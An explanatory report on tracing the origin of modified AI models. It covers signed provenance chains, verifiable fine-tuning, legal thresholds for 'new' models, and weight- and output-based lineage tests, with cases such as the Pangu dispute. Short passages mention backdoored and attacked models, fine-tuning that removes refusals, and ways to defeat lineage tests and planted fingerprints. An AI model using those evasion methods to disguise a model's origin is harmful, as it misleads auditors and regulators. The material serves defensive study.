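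1. Check the parent's signature against the identity of the expected signer.
2. Make the change.
3. Write a record with the parent's hash, its signer and the hash of the new model.
4. Sign the record and the new files.

Under the Coalition's guidance, a modifier can also copy information from the parent's record into its own after checking it. For example, Birch could repeat Alder's licence. It would help to mark such entries as Alder's claims, because readers might otherwise assume that Birch had investigated them.

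The next example has four models. Maple, another fictional volunteer, fine-tunes Birch's model to give shorter answers and uploads the result without a signature. Cedar then quantizes Maple's model.

| Model | How the producer made it | Hash of the weights | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 1.2 | Trained from scratch | 9c41… | Signed manifest |
| Birch 1.0 | Fine-tuned Alder 1.2 | b730… | Signed record with 9c41… as the parent |
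| Maple | Fine-tuned Birch 1.0 | 52ea… | Unsigned note, "based on Birch 1.0" |
| Cedar | Quantized Maple's model | c816… | Signed record with 52ea… as the parent |

The hospital downloads Cedar's model, hashes the file and gets c816…. It checks Cedar's signature and finds 52ea… listed as the parent, then downloads Maple's model and confirms that its hash is 52ea…. If Cedar's record includes the recipe, calibration file and software build, the hospital or a rebuilder can repeat the quantization. If the result also hashes to c816…, that would show that Cedar's model comes from Maple's, even if nobody trusts Cedar.

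Next the hospital looks for a signed record of how Maple made 52ea… and finds none. Alder's and Birch's signatures are still valid, but no signed record connects their models to Maple's. The note on Maple's page may be true, mistaken or a lie, and even if it is true, it contains no information about what Maple used for training.

Maple can repair the chain, even years later, by signing a record that lists b730… as the parent and 52ea… as the result, because the hashes don't change. The hospital would still have to take Maple's word for the training. Cedar can't repair the chain by adding "descended from Alder 1.2" to its own record, because it has no better evidence than the hospital has. If nobody can reach Maple, the hospital has to treat 52ea… as a model of unknown origin. It could test the model thoroughly or go back to Birch 1.0, whose signed chain is intact.

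The gap also means that if Alder 1.2 turns out to have a backdoor, Cedar's users may never hear about it, because a search of signed records for 9c41… leads to Birch 1.0 but not to Cedar.

Even if the chain were complete, outsiders could verify Cedar's quantization by repeating it, but they would mostly have to take Birch's word for the fine-tuning. Test results for the original also don't automatically apply to modified copies. If Alder signed a benchmark score for 9c41…, it would apply only to those weights, and both rounds of fine-tuning could have changed how the model performs.

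### Why fine-tuning is harder to repeat

Quantization processes the weights once, can run on an ordinary processor, and needs no private data except the calibration file. Fine-tuning takes many steps, and GPU rounding differences build up over them. Repeating Birch's fine-tuning would also require the clinic letters.

Better records help only if they contain enough detail. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed claims that include the accelerator type and driver versions, but as hashes. A checker could use the hashes to confirm a guess about Birch's equipment, but not to find out what equipment to set up.

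Several research groups are trying to make training checkable anyway. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a 1.6-billion-parameter language model whose pretraining outsiders can repeat step by step. Their company, Gensyn, wrote software that adds numbers in a fixed order on every kind of hardware and supplies the training text in an order that doesn't depend on the number of machines. A single consumer GPU or Apple computer can therefore reproduce exactly what the original cluster computed.

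On six machines with eight GPUs each, the software ran at about a fifth of the speed of ordinary optimized software, and the whole project took 29.5 days. Partly for that reason, Gensyn trained the model on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and Gensyn's model scores lower on benchmarks.

Checking the run also takes a lot of computation. At the speed of one GPU in Gensyn's single-machine test, repeating one full-sized step would take about 15 minutes, and repeating the whole run would take more than two years. Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps. Their strongest claim, that the final hash proves the model's entire history, holds only if honest volunteers check all 80,957 steps. Gensyn also describes its core software as proprietary, so outsiders would be using Gensyn's own tool to check its work.

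### Checking only part of the training

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a method for checking fine-tuning that takes less computation. A company that trains a LoRA adapter for a customer records every step, saves regular checkpoints and commits to the records with hashes. An auditor then chooses steps at random and repeats them from the nearest checkpoint. Because the auditor chooses only after the company has committed to its records, the company can't tell in advance which steps will be checked.

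In one test, they planted a false report at step 35 of a 100-step run, along with two other faults. The auditor drew ten steps at random, accepted seven, then rejected step 35 and stopped. Even so, the audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Spot checks can easily miss isolated faults. If one step in 200 is bad, a random check of ten steps has only a 5% chance of including it.

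Xia and colleagues also tried checking steps with unusual training statistics more often. In a smaller model, this cut the time needed to catch learning-rate changes by 49% to 67%, but catching skipped steps took 38% longer. Those savings are optimistic estimates because the researchers used their knowledge of the planted faults to decide how many steps to check.

The system made training 13% to 50% slower for models with seven billion parameters, mainly because it forces the GPU to compute repeatably. The researchers repeated 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but the auditor needs the same type of GPU and the same software as the trainer.

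The auditor in that design sees the weights and the data. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a provider keeps its weights secret. The paper's system, AFTUNE, starts from a published hash of the base model and records the training state at regular intervals. A protected area of the provider's processor later repeats small pieces of the training and sends the result to the customer. Hardware attestation lets the customer check which program ran there.

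AFTUNE added 11% to 28% to the training time of a 14-billion-parameter model. It also stored 179 to 304 gigabytes of evidence for less than two minutes of ordinary training, which would be a serious burden for long runs. Checking 5% of the pieces gave an 87% chance of detecting that the provider had skipped a quarter of the steps. Small changes to the weights are harder to detect. When a provider tampered with 10% of the weights, checking half of the pieces gave a 50% chance of detection with one setting and 75% with a finer one.

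AFTUNE and *OVIG* (2026) both accept small rounding differences. *OVIG* compares the direction and size of each training update across different kinds of hardware. Experience with quantization is a reason to be cautious about such tolerances, but Jin and colleagues found that the attacks they tried on model weights needed changes far larger than the rounding errors.

### Mathematical proofs of training

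Zero-knowledge proofs require neither repeated training nor trusted hardware. The trainer produces a mathematical proof that it followed the stated steps, and the customer can check the proof without seeing the weights or the data. *VeriLoRA* (2025) applies this to LoRA fine-tuning for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, and the customer's check takes less than four seconds.

Producing the proof takes far longer. For each training example, the trainer needs 122 to 249 seconds for the proof and another 156 to 554 seconds for its cryptographic commitments. If Birch trained a LoRA adapter for a three-billion-parameter model with three passes over 10,000 clinic letters, the proof and commitments would take about 97 days on one GPU, even at the shortest of these times. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) aims to tie such proofs to the origin of the data and to rules about its use, which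 would bring them closer to a full provenance record.

| System | What the checker relies on | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open-1B (Donaghy and colleagues) | Exact repetition on many kinds of hardware | Training about five times slower on six machines |
| ReplayAudit (Xia and colleagues) | Exact repetition of sampled steps on matching hardware | 13% to 50% more training time at seven billion parameters |
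| AFTUNE (Jin and colleagues) | Protected hardware and sampled pieces | 11% to 36% more training time for two language models, plus 131 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 examples |
| *VeriLoRA* | A mathematical proof | About 5 to 13 minutes per training example |

All four systems need the trainer to set up the software before training begins. Birch could use one for its next model, but it couldn't produce the same evidence for Birch 1.0.

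## When does the law treat a modified model as a new one?

Lawmakers require more than a small correction before they treat a modified model as a new one. Where they set that threshold determines who, if anyone, has to document a fine-tuned model. A model's hash changes whether a company corrects one setting or retrains the model from scratch, so a law that relied on hashes alone would make companies redo their paperwork after every small correction.

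The EU AI Act recognizes that people can modify or fine-tune general-purpose AI models "into new models", but it doesn't specify when a modification creates a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published in July 2025, provide a criterion. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It can revise them at any time. It appears not to have published a revised version by early December 2026, and in April 2026 the FAQ of its AI Act service desk still gave the same criterion.

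### The one-third criterion

A party that changes another provider's general-purpose model (a "downstream modifier") becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because these effects are hard to measure, the Commission also treats a modification as an indicative case if it used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

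If the original model took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴. A company that fine-tunes the model with 10²² operations reaches 0.5% of that threshold.

Fine-tuning normally doesn't change the number of parameters, so using a third of the original compute means training on about a third as much data. If Alder trained its model on six trillion tokens, Birch would have to fine-tune it on about two trillion to reach the threshold. The Commission chose a relative threshold because, under a fixed one, fine-tuning on the same data could take the modifier of a large model over the threshold but not the modifier of a small one.

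Producers don't always publish how much computing power they used. A modifier who can't be expected to know the figure, and can't estimate it, uses a fixed threshold instead.

| What the modifier knows | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The original's training compute, exactly or as an estimate | A third of that figure |
| Only that the original has systemic risk | A third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
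| Only that the original is some other general-purpose model | A third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations |

The fixed thresholds are usually lower than the one calculated from the original model's compute. If the modifier in the example couldn't find out or estimate that compute, the threshold would drop from 2 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²² operations, sixty times lower. A company that fine-tuned the model with 5 × 10²² operations would then meet the criterion only because it lacked the original model's compute figure. Modifiers therefore have good reason to ask for the figure, and producers could make asking unnecessary by including it in their provenance records.

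Birch's training is far below the threshold either way. If Alder's model has eight billion parameters and Birch made three passes over 10,000 letters of 500 tokens each, the training took about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a forty-thousandth of the lowest threshold.

### What counts toward the third

For most models, the Commission counts only the operations that directly update the model's parameters. For models with systemic risk, it also counts other work that improves the model, such as generating private synthetic data. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computing power used to generate all 100. Testing the model doesn't count in either case.

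Quantization takes little or no training, so a volunteer like Cedar wouldn't meet the criterion even after rewriting every weight. Merging is harder to classify because the Commission counts the training of all the combined weights toward a merged model's cumulative compute, but doesn't explain whether the second parent's training is part of "the modification". If it is, merging two models trained with equal compute would far exceed the threshold, even though averaging their weights takes very little computation. If it isn't, merging would almost never reach it.

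Estimates of training compute may be off by up to 30%. In the example, a modifier who reports 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations may have used anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.3 × 10²⁴, which could be above or below the threshold.

It can also be unclear who modified a model, because some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them its weights. The Commission would judge such cases individually and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, which would favor treating the original provider as the modifier.

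A modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for its own changes. It must document what it modified, unless the exemption for open models applies. It also needs a copyright policy and a public summary covering the data it added. If the original has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess those risks.

### One legal model, many releases

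Under the guidelines, Alder's own later training never creates a new model. The guidelines treat a model as starting with its large pre-training run, the main round of training on broad data, and count everything Alder or its contractors do afterwards as part of the same model. If Alder and Birch each trained the model in the example for another 3 × 10²⁴ operations, Birch would probably become the provider of a new model, while Alder would have updated its existing one.

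The European Commission says developers often make small changes to models after release, and sometimes retrain them more heavily and sell the result under a new name. It found no good boundary between important and unimportant changes. Treating every version from one pre-training run as the same model at least gives companies certainty.

A new name therefore doesn't make a model legally new. The names GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, don't show whether the two models share a pre-training run, and the Commission accepts that answering such a question may require unpublished training details.

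One legal model can therefore include dozens of sets of weights, each with its own hash. Alder has to keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's life. Unless Alder separates the versions, an official reading the file in 2030 may be unable to tell which statements applied to version 1.2. A list of versions with their dates and manifest hashes would solve this. Alder should also record which pre-training run each version came from, because that determines whether two releases are legally the same model.

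The definition also affects which releases qualify for the delay until August 2027 for older models. In *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), the law firm Clifford Chance asked whether later changes to such a model could end the delay and found the guidelines' answer incomplete. The Commission's FAQ partly answers this, since it indicates that the delay may still cover a release that comes out today. For example, Qwen3.8-27B came out in August 2026, but if it shares a pre-training run with a model that Qwen put on the EU market before August 2025, Alibaba would have until August 2027 to document it.

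A provider's duties can change even when the modified model still counts as the same model. If Alder's extra training raised the model's total training compute from 6 × 10²⁴ operations to more than 10²⁵, the Act would presume that the model had systemic risk, and Alder would have two weeks to notify the Commission.

### Do small modifications add up?

Suppose four companies fine-tune the model in the example, each starting from the previous company's version and using 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Together they do as much training as the original producer did, but none reaches the threshold of 2 × 10²⁴.

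The guidelines don't settle whether any of the four companies becomes a provider. They refer to "the modification" in the singular and give no rule for adding up several modifications, whether by different companies or one company over time. It is also unclear whether the "original model" for the fourth company is the first producer's release or the third company's version.

The best argument for adding up successive modifications is that the underlying test concerns how much the model has changed, and four moderate changes can transform a model as thoroughly as one large change. Without a combined total, a company could also avoid the rules by splitting a long training run into four short ones. But the fourth company in a chain may be unable to find out what the first three did, and holding it responsible for their training would be harsh. A company that makes all the changes itself knows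 what it did, so keeping a running total would be prudent. For a chain of companies, anyone could calculate the total if each signed record included the computing power used in that step.

### Cheap changes with large effects

The European Commission set the threshold high so that most fine-tuning would remain free of provider duties and developers could build on existing models without heavy paperwork, according to its general FAQ. In 2025 it expected few modifications to meet the criterion, though more might do so as companies spend more on them. Without a high threshold, a volunteer like Maple, who only wanted shorter answers, might need a copyright policy.

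The main objection is that the computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. Liu and Tsai's attack on a quantized model, for example, changed only the numbers for a single word. A short fine-tune could teach a model about dangerous pathogens or stop it from refusing to discuss them.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that if fine-tuning doesn't create a new model, perhaps nobody has to update the model's documentation, even though the new data may have given it different biases and risks. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible. That would be odd in this example, since Alder, the original provider, has never seen the clinic letters and may not know that Birch exists.

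Under the guidelines, a small fine-tune that significantly altered a model's capabilities could still make the modifier a provider, because the threshold of one third of the original compute is only an indicative sign. The Commission's general FAQ is less precise and says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A small company that read only the FAQ would reasonably check its compute use and nothing else.

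*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes testing behaviour directly. An assessor could compare the original and modified models' scores across a range of abilities, or compare their answers question by question. Comparing answers can reveal more, because two models that each get 80 out of 100 questions right may have missed entirely different ones. In that case, one model is right and the other wrong on 40 questions.

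Pacchiardi and colleagues treat computing power and the amount of data as easier-to-measure substitutes for changes in behaviour, though researchers would first have to check them against measured changes. They leave the threshold to policymakers. Testing behaviour directly would catch some important changes that take too little computing power to reach a threshold, but every modifier would need to run the tests, including the volunteers whom the Commission wanted to spare. The legal scholar Hacker suggests sharing the work through joint testing and a database of models and their modifications.

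### High-risk systems and Article 25

The EU AI Act treats a high-risk AI system as new after a "substantial modification" and requires another conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements before sale. A modification is substantial, regardless of computing power, if the provider didn't plan for it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

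Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and so responsible for it, by putting its name on one already on the market, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. If the hospital extended Birch's product from ranking emergency patients to deciding who gets an intensive-care bed, the hospital could become the provider. Birch would no longer be the provider of that system but would generally have to give the hospital the information it needed to comply.

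Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, works through several cases for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. In one, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. It then uses the system to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and adds analysis of video recordings. This is likely to be a substantial modification. Schnurr finds other changes harder to classify:

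- retraining the system on the latest twelve months of applications
- adjusting the scoring weights through the vendor's own settings page
- replacing the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version

Adjusting the scoring weights could change who gets a job without changing any code or training data, so a hash of the model would stay the same. The hash also stays the same when a company connects a general-purpose chat system to software that ranks job applicants, but Schnurr concludes that the company then becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The law is less clear about human-resources staff who merely use a general assistant to summarize CVs. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on such questions.

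These rules partly fill the gap that Orrick identified. Birch isn't the provider of a new general-purpose model, but as the provider of a high-risk system it will have to describe how it modified Alder's model. That duty starts in December 2027 and doesn't cover the many fine-tuned models that aren't used for high-risk purposes.

### California's trigger

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing ...", in the words of the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The phrase contains no figure comparable to the EU's one third. According to the law firm ZwillGen, this duty applies to all frontier developers, while some of the law's other duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

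California differs most from the EU in how it treats a developer's changes to its own model. If a developer substantially retrains a frontier model and releases it again, California requires a new report, while the EU requires an update to the existing documentation. California's reports are public, so they could give outsiders a dated history of major versions. That history would omit minor versions, and each developer initially decides which of its changes are substantial.

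AB 2013, California's law on training data, has a similar trigger but covers many more systems, according to the bill digest published by CalMatters. Birch might therefore have to describe its clinic letters in California even though it is far below the EU's one-third threshold.

### Changes approved in advance

A medical device manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and the expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A significant change outside the plan needs a new submission.

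If Birch sold its product in the US, its plan might allow retraining on new letters every three months, as long as each version still caught at least 95% of urgent cases in a fixed test. Birch could record each version's manifest hash beside its test result and the part of the plan that permitted the change.

The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider determined in advance, and that were part of the initial assessment, are not substantial modifications. Schnurr notes that providers can therefore choose to define that assessment more broadly so that they need fewer reassessments later.

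| Rule | Can a developer's own update trigger it? | What counts as a new model or system | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | No | A significant change by another party, with a third of the original compute as the sign | The modifier becomes a provider |
| EU, high-risk systems | Yes | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | A new assessment, sometimes with a new provider |
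| California SB 53 | Yes | A "substantially modified" frontier model | A new public report |
| US medical devices | Yes | A significant change outside the authorized plan | A new submission to the FDA |

Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that a provider can guarantee in advance how a modified model will behave. They know of no technique that limits how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and don't expect one soon. A plan like Birch's depends less on prediction, because Birch must test each version before using it. But if the test is a fixed set of urgent cases, it may miss a new kind of error.

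A plan for one product also doesn't cover its effects on others. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide when to alert staff after surgery. The first system's vendor updates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives scores unlike those it was tested on, and its alerts may become less reliable. An investigator who checked only the second system's version history would find no change.

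## Can a model's origin be recovered when its records are missing?

Maple's unsigned note, "based on Birch 1.0", was weak evidence, but most models on Hugging Face lack even that. Uploaders can name a model's parent in an optional "base_model" field, but nobody verifies the entry. In *TensorDex*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026 and found usable information about the parent in only 25.8%. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives a similar figure, 29.6% of 1.9 million models, and reports that only 7.1% named a training dataset.

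A model trained from scratch has no parent, so its field should be blank. Lan and colleagues classify 99.6% of the site's models as fine-tuned, which would mean this explains few of the blanks, but that classification is uncertain because so many models lack the field. Some uploaders may name the parent elsewhere, such as in the model card, which describes the model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67% of models.

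Popular models are better documented, but 54.3% of the most downloaded fifth still have no parent information. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the top 200 models account for 49.6% of all downloads. Volunteers could research those 200 by hand, but the other 2.7 million models are too many to research this way.

The existing entries aren't always right either. According to Lan and colleagues, users often copy them from other repositories. If Maple had copied Birch's entry, its model would appear to descend directly from Alder's. Counts of descendants also depend on the tags used. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, or more than 200,000 if it includes every model that tags Qwen.

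Without reliable records, investigators have to look for traces of the parent model in the model itself. They can use three kinds of test, each of which starts from the null hypothesis that the two models are unrelated, which strong evidence can overturn.

| Test | Access needed | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | Both models' files | The two models started from separate random weights |
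| Comparing outputs | Answers from both models and from several unrelated ones | The suspect agrees with the supposed parent no more than with unrelated models |
| Planted fingerprint | The producer's secret and answers from the suspect | The suspect has no connection to the secret |

Researchers often report the strength of the evidence as a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the null hypothesis is true.

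### Comparing weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which are small calculations that run side by side. Swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. Training starts from random weights, so the units end up in a random order. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but doesn't change their order.

Suppose an investigator takes a layer with five units from each of two models and pairs each unit with its closest match in the other model. If one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, each unit should match the one in the same position. If the models are unrelated, the matches fall in random order. Five units have 120 possible orders, so the chance of all five lining up at random is one in 120, a p-value of about 0.008. With ten units, the chance is one in 3,628,800.

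Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues built a test on this idea in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). It measures how closely the matched order follows the original order and combines the results from all layers. They tried it on 21 models with the same architecture, which gave 210 pairs, 69 of them related. Every related pair had a p-value close to zero, many too small for the computer to represent. The unrelated pairs they show in detail had p-values between 0.16 and 0.88.

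The investigator sets the false-positive rate by choosing a p-value threshold. At 0.05, the test would wrongly flag one unrelated pair in 20. The p-values for related models are so small that an investigator can use a threshold of one in a billion and still detect them.

The test also worked after heavy fine-tuning. Llemma, one of the related models, had received further training equal to 37.5% of the original training of its ancestor, Llama 2. That exceeds the EU's one-third criterion, so a model can legally count as new and still have an easily recognizable parent. Zhu and colleagues also checked for false alarms by training two models on the same data with different random starting weights. The test correctly treated them as unrelated.

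Someone hiding a model's origin can defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second version. In many language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and anyone who shuffles one set must shuffle the other in the same way or the model stops working properly. The second version matches the two models' units twice, once with each set, and checks whether the results agree. It doesn't give an exact p-value, but its scores behaved like p-values on the 141 unrelated pairs and were close to zero for all the related pairs.

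The second version still recognized a fine-tuned Llama 2 model after the researchers replaced any one of its 32 feed-forward blocks (the part of each layer that contains these units) with a newly trained block twice as wide. It also works on pruned models, which producers make by removing parts of a larger model. Meta had said it pruned Llama 3.2-3B from Llama 3.1-8B, and the test identified which layers of the larger model had probably gone into the smaller one.

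Some weight comparisons give a similarity score without a p-value. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) found that one such score, PDF, was high even for models that different teams had trained independently. A score like that means little until someone has measured what is normal for unrelated models. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) does calculate p-values. Its method compares only one pair of matrices at a time, so it can run on modest computers.

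### Searching for an unknown parent

The hospital may have no particular parent in mind. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that compares a model with 37 well-known base models. For a model with seven billion parameters, the tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of samples from fixed positions in the weights, which avoids downloading the full 15 gigabytes. It then estimates the probability that the model descends from each candidate, and names no parent if the evidence is weak.

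Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 models whose parents were documented by the organizations involved. It ranked the right parent first every time and produced no false matches in 107 comparisons between models from different families, a result they describe as "no errors at this scale". Zero errors in 107 comparisons is still compatible with a true error rate of almost 3%. At that rate, a scan of all of Hugging Face could wrongly flag tens of thousands of uploaders.

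The tool can also recognize quantized models, even though quantization changes every hash. A 4-bit version of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 for similarity with the original, where 1 is a perfect match, and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. But at four bits, rounding errors and light fine-tuning look alike. The hospital could use the tool to identify the base model that Cedar's file comes from, but not to confirm that Cedar only quantized it.

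Merged models need a different calculation, which estimates each parent's share. If the same weight is 0.30 in one parent, 0.10 in the other and 0.15 in the merged model, the first parent contributed a quarter. A single weight is unreliable, so the tool finds the shares that best fit about half a million sampled weights. For Monarch-7B, a merge of three models with published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, it estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. But it labelled the evidence for a merge ambiguous, because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added noise.

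This works only if the investigator supplies the right candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out a model's true parent but included its grandparents, the tool assigned 44% to one of the grandparents. It also found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, which its producer had made by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

### Comparing outputs

If the suspect is available only as an online service, the investigator has to work from its answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send random prompts to the suspect and the supposed parent and count how often both produce the same next token. Because all language models agree some of the time, they do the same with control models, which are unrelated to the suspect but have similar abilities.

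Suppose Alder suspects that a rival's service runs on Alder's model. On 1,000 prompts, the service agrees with Alder's model 520 times and with the closest control 440 times. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur about twice in 10,000 tries, so Alder has good evidence of a connection. With the same percentages on only 100 prompts, the p-value is about 0.13, and the evidence is too weak. The service has to agree with the supposed parent more often than with every control, and the researchers adjust the threshold for the number of comparisons.

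They tested the method on two collections totaling more than 600 models. In the table, precision is the share of the test's positive findings that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models that the test found.

| Prompts per model | Models with 1 to 4 billion parameters | Models with under 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Precision 100%, recall 81% | Precision 95%, recall 56% |
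| 1,000 | Precision 99%, recall 86% | Precision 94%, recall 68% |
| 2,000 | Precision 98%, recall 89% | Precision 92%, recall 77% |

Using more prompts increased the proportion of false alarms here, although more data usually makes a statistical test more reliable. With more data, the test can detect small similarities, some of which have causes other than descent. For example, two medical models trained independently on similar textbooks may agree unusually often. The p-value rules out chance as the explanation, but not shared training data.

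The controls matter just as much. With only four controls, chosen at random, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included many specialized models. Precision also depends on what share of the tested models are derived from others. In the collection of smaller models, 383 of 531 were. In a group where few models were derived, false alarms would make up a larger share of the positive findings.

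Nikolić and colleagues assume that the suspect model's owner isn't trying to evade the test, and *Stemma* (2026), a later method, assumes the same. *Stemma* needs only text from the suspect, but it needs the probabilities that the supposed parent assigns to each possible next token, so it suits a producer checking for copies of its own model.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) handles shared training data better. Language models tend to memorize texts from late in training better than texts from early in training. Alder can therefore check whether how well the suspect model memorized Alder's training texts tracks the order in which Alder used them. Another company might have used the same texts, but it is very unlikely to have used them in the same random order. The test gives exact p-values, but it is expensive to run, and outsiders can run it only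 if Alder discloses at least part of its training order.

### Fingerprints planted in advance

A producer can also prepare for a dispute before releasing its model. Zhu and colleagues describe a scheme in which the producer fine-tunes the model on a secret random string. Later, the producer gives a suspect model the beginning of the string and checks whether the model completes the rest.

If the ending is six random digits, an unrelated model would guess it about once in a million tries. The producer needs only ordinary access to the suspect model, so the test works on online services. To convince others, the producer should publish a hash of the secret before releasing its model. Otherwise, a dishonest producer could ask a rival's model to continue some text and then claim that the answer had been its secret.

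The test can thus have a tiny false-positive rate, but determining how often it misses a real copy is much harder. According to Nikolić and colleagues, most schemes of this kind offer no guaranteed level of confidence, and planting the secret may make the model slightly worse. Further training can weaken the fingerprint, and whoever runs a copy can filter out suspicious prompts. Bin Adil and Aamir cite research in which attackers defeated fingerprints that experts had considered robust. The method also doesn't work for models released without a fingerprint.

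### The Pangu dispute

Huawei released the files of Pangu Pro MoE on June 30, 2025, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused the company of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had said it trained the model from scratch.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compared four matrices in each layer of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B. For each matrix, the researchers calculated the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the weights are. Plotting these values from the first layer to the last gave four curves per model. The two models' curves had an average correlation of 0.927, where 1 means an identical shape. Most other pairs among the twelve models in the study scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

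They argued that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen's model, meaning it had copied the weights into a larger network with many specialized parts and continued training. They pointed out that Qwen had upcycled one of its own models and that the curves had stayed similar.

In a July 5 statement quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that the model was "based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". It acknowledged using some open-source code from others. The lab was not conceding the accusation, because code is separate from a model's weights, but similar code could explain some similarities in design.

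According to zhangxinyue (2025), commenters on Chinese forums objected that standard deviations can't establish that two models are related. The objection had some merit, because a standard deviation reduces millions of weights to one number, and two matrices with completely different weights can have the same standard deviation. Yoon and colleagues also found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, so the correlation of 0.927 was less exceptional than a comparison with unrelated models suggests. Pangu's tokenizer also differs from Qwen's. The paper's explanation, that Huawei had randomly reset the weights for tokens that didn't match, was a guess.

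The accusation still rested on more than one matching number, since all four curves matched closely and the models' feed-forward layers were also similar. Comparing individual hidden units would have given much stronger evidence, and the files needed to do so were public. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that an archived copy survived. Bin Adil and Aamir write that the dispute continued in the press without a neutral party able to rerun the numbers. Whether Pangu contained Qwen's weights remained unsettled.

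### An undeclared base that the company confirmed

Cursor confirmed within days that Composer 2 had started from Kimi K2.5, so nobody needed statistics to establish its origin. Outsiders couldn't have compared the two models' weights, because Cursor had not published Composer 2's.

According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model came from the base. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing power as Kimi's, which is nine times the EU's one-third threshold. Cursor could fairly call Composer 2 a substantially new model, but Kimi's part in it was still relevant.

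### What a match leaves open

Even an extremely small p-value from a weight comparison shows only that two models have a common origin. Suppose Birch finds that its model is related to one from a competitor, Elm. Elm may have copied Birch's model, Birch may have copied Elm's, or both may have independently fine-tuned Alder's model. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish between these cases.

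Researchers are now working on how to tell which of two related models descends from the other. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether a method can pick a model's direct parent from a list that may also include its siblings and more distant ancestors. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (November 2026) uses the fact that when a fine-tuned model predicts its training examples unusually well, models made from it do too. If Birch's model predicts the clinic letters unusually well, so should any model made from it, while Alder's should not. If Elm's model also predicts them unusually well, it probably descends from Birch's, unless Elm had the letters too. The method needs the probabilities that each model assigns to a text, which many online services don't provide.

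Neither kind of comparison gives a date. Upload dates can mislead, because someone who obtains a model before its release can publish a copy first. A signature in a transparency log is better evidence, since it shows that Alder had a particular set of weights by a certain day. If everyone had used signature chaining, it would also have recorded which model was derived from which.

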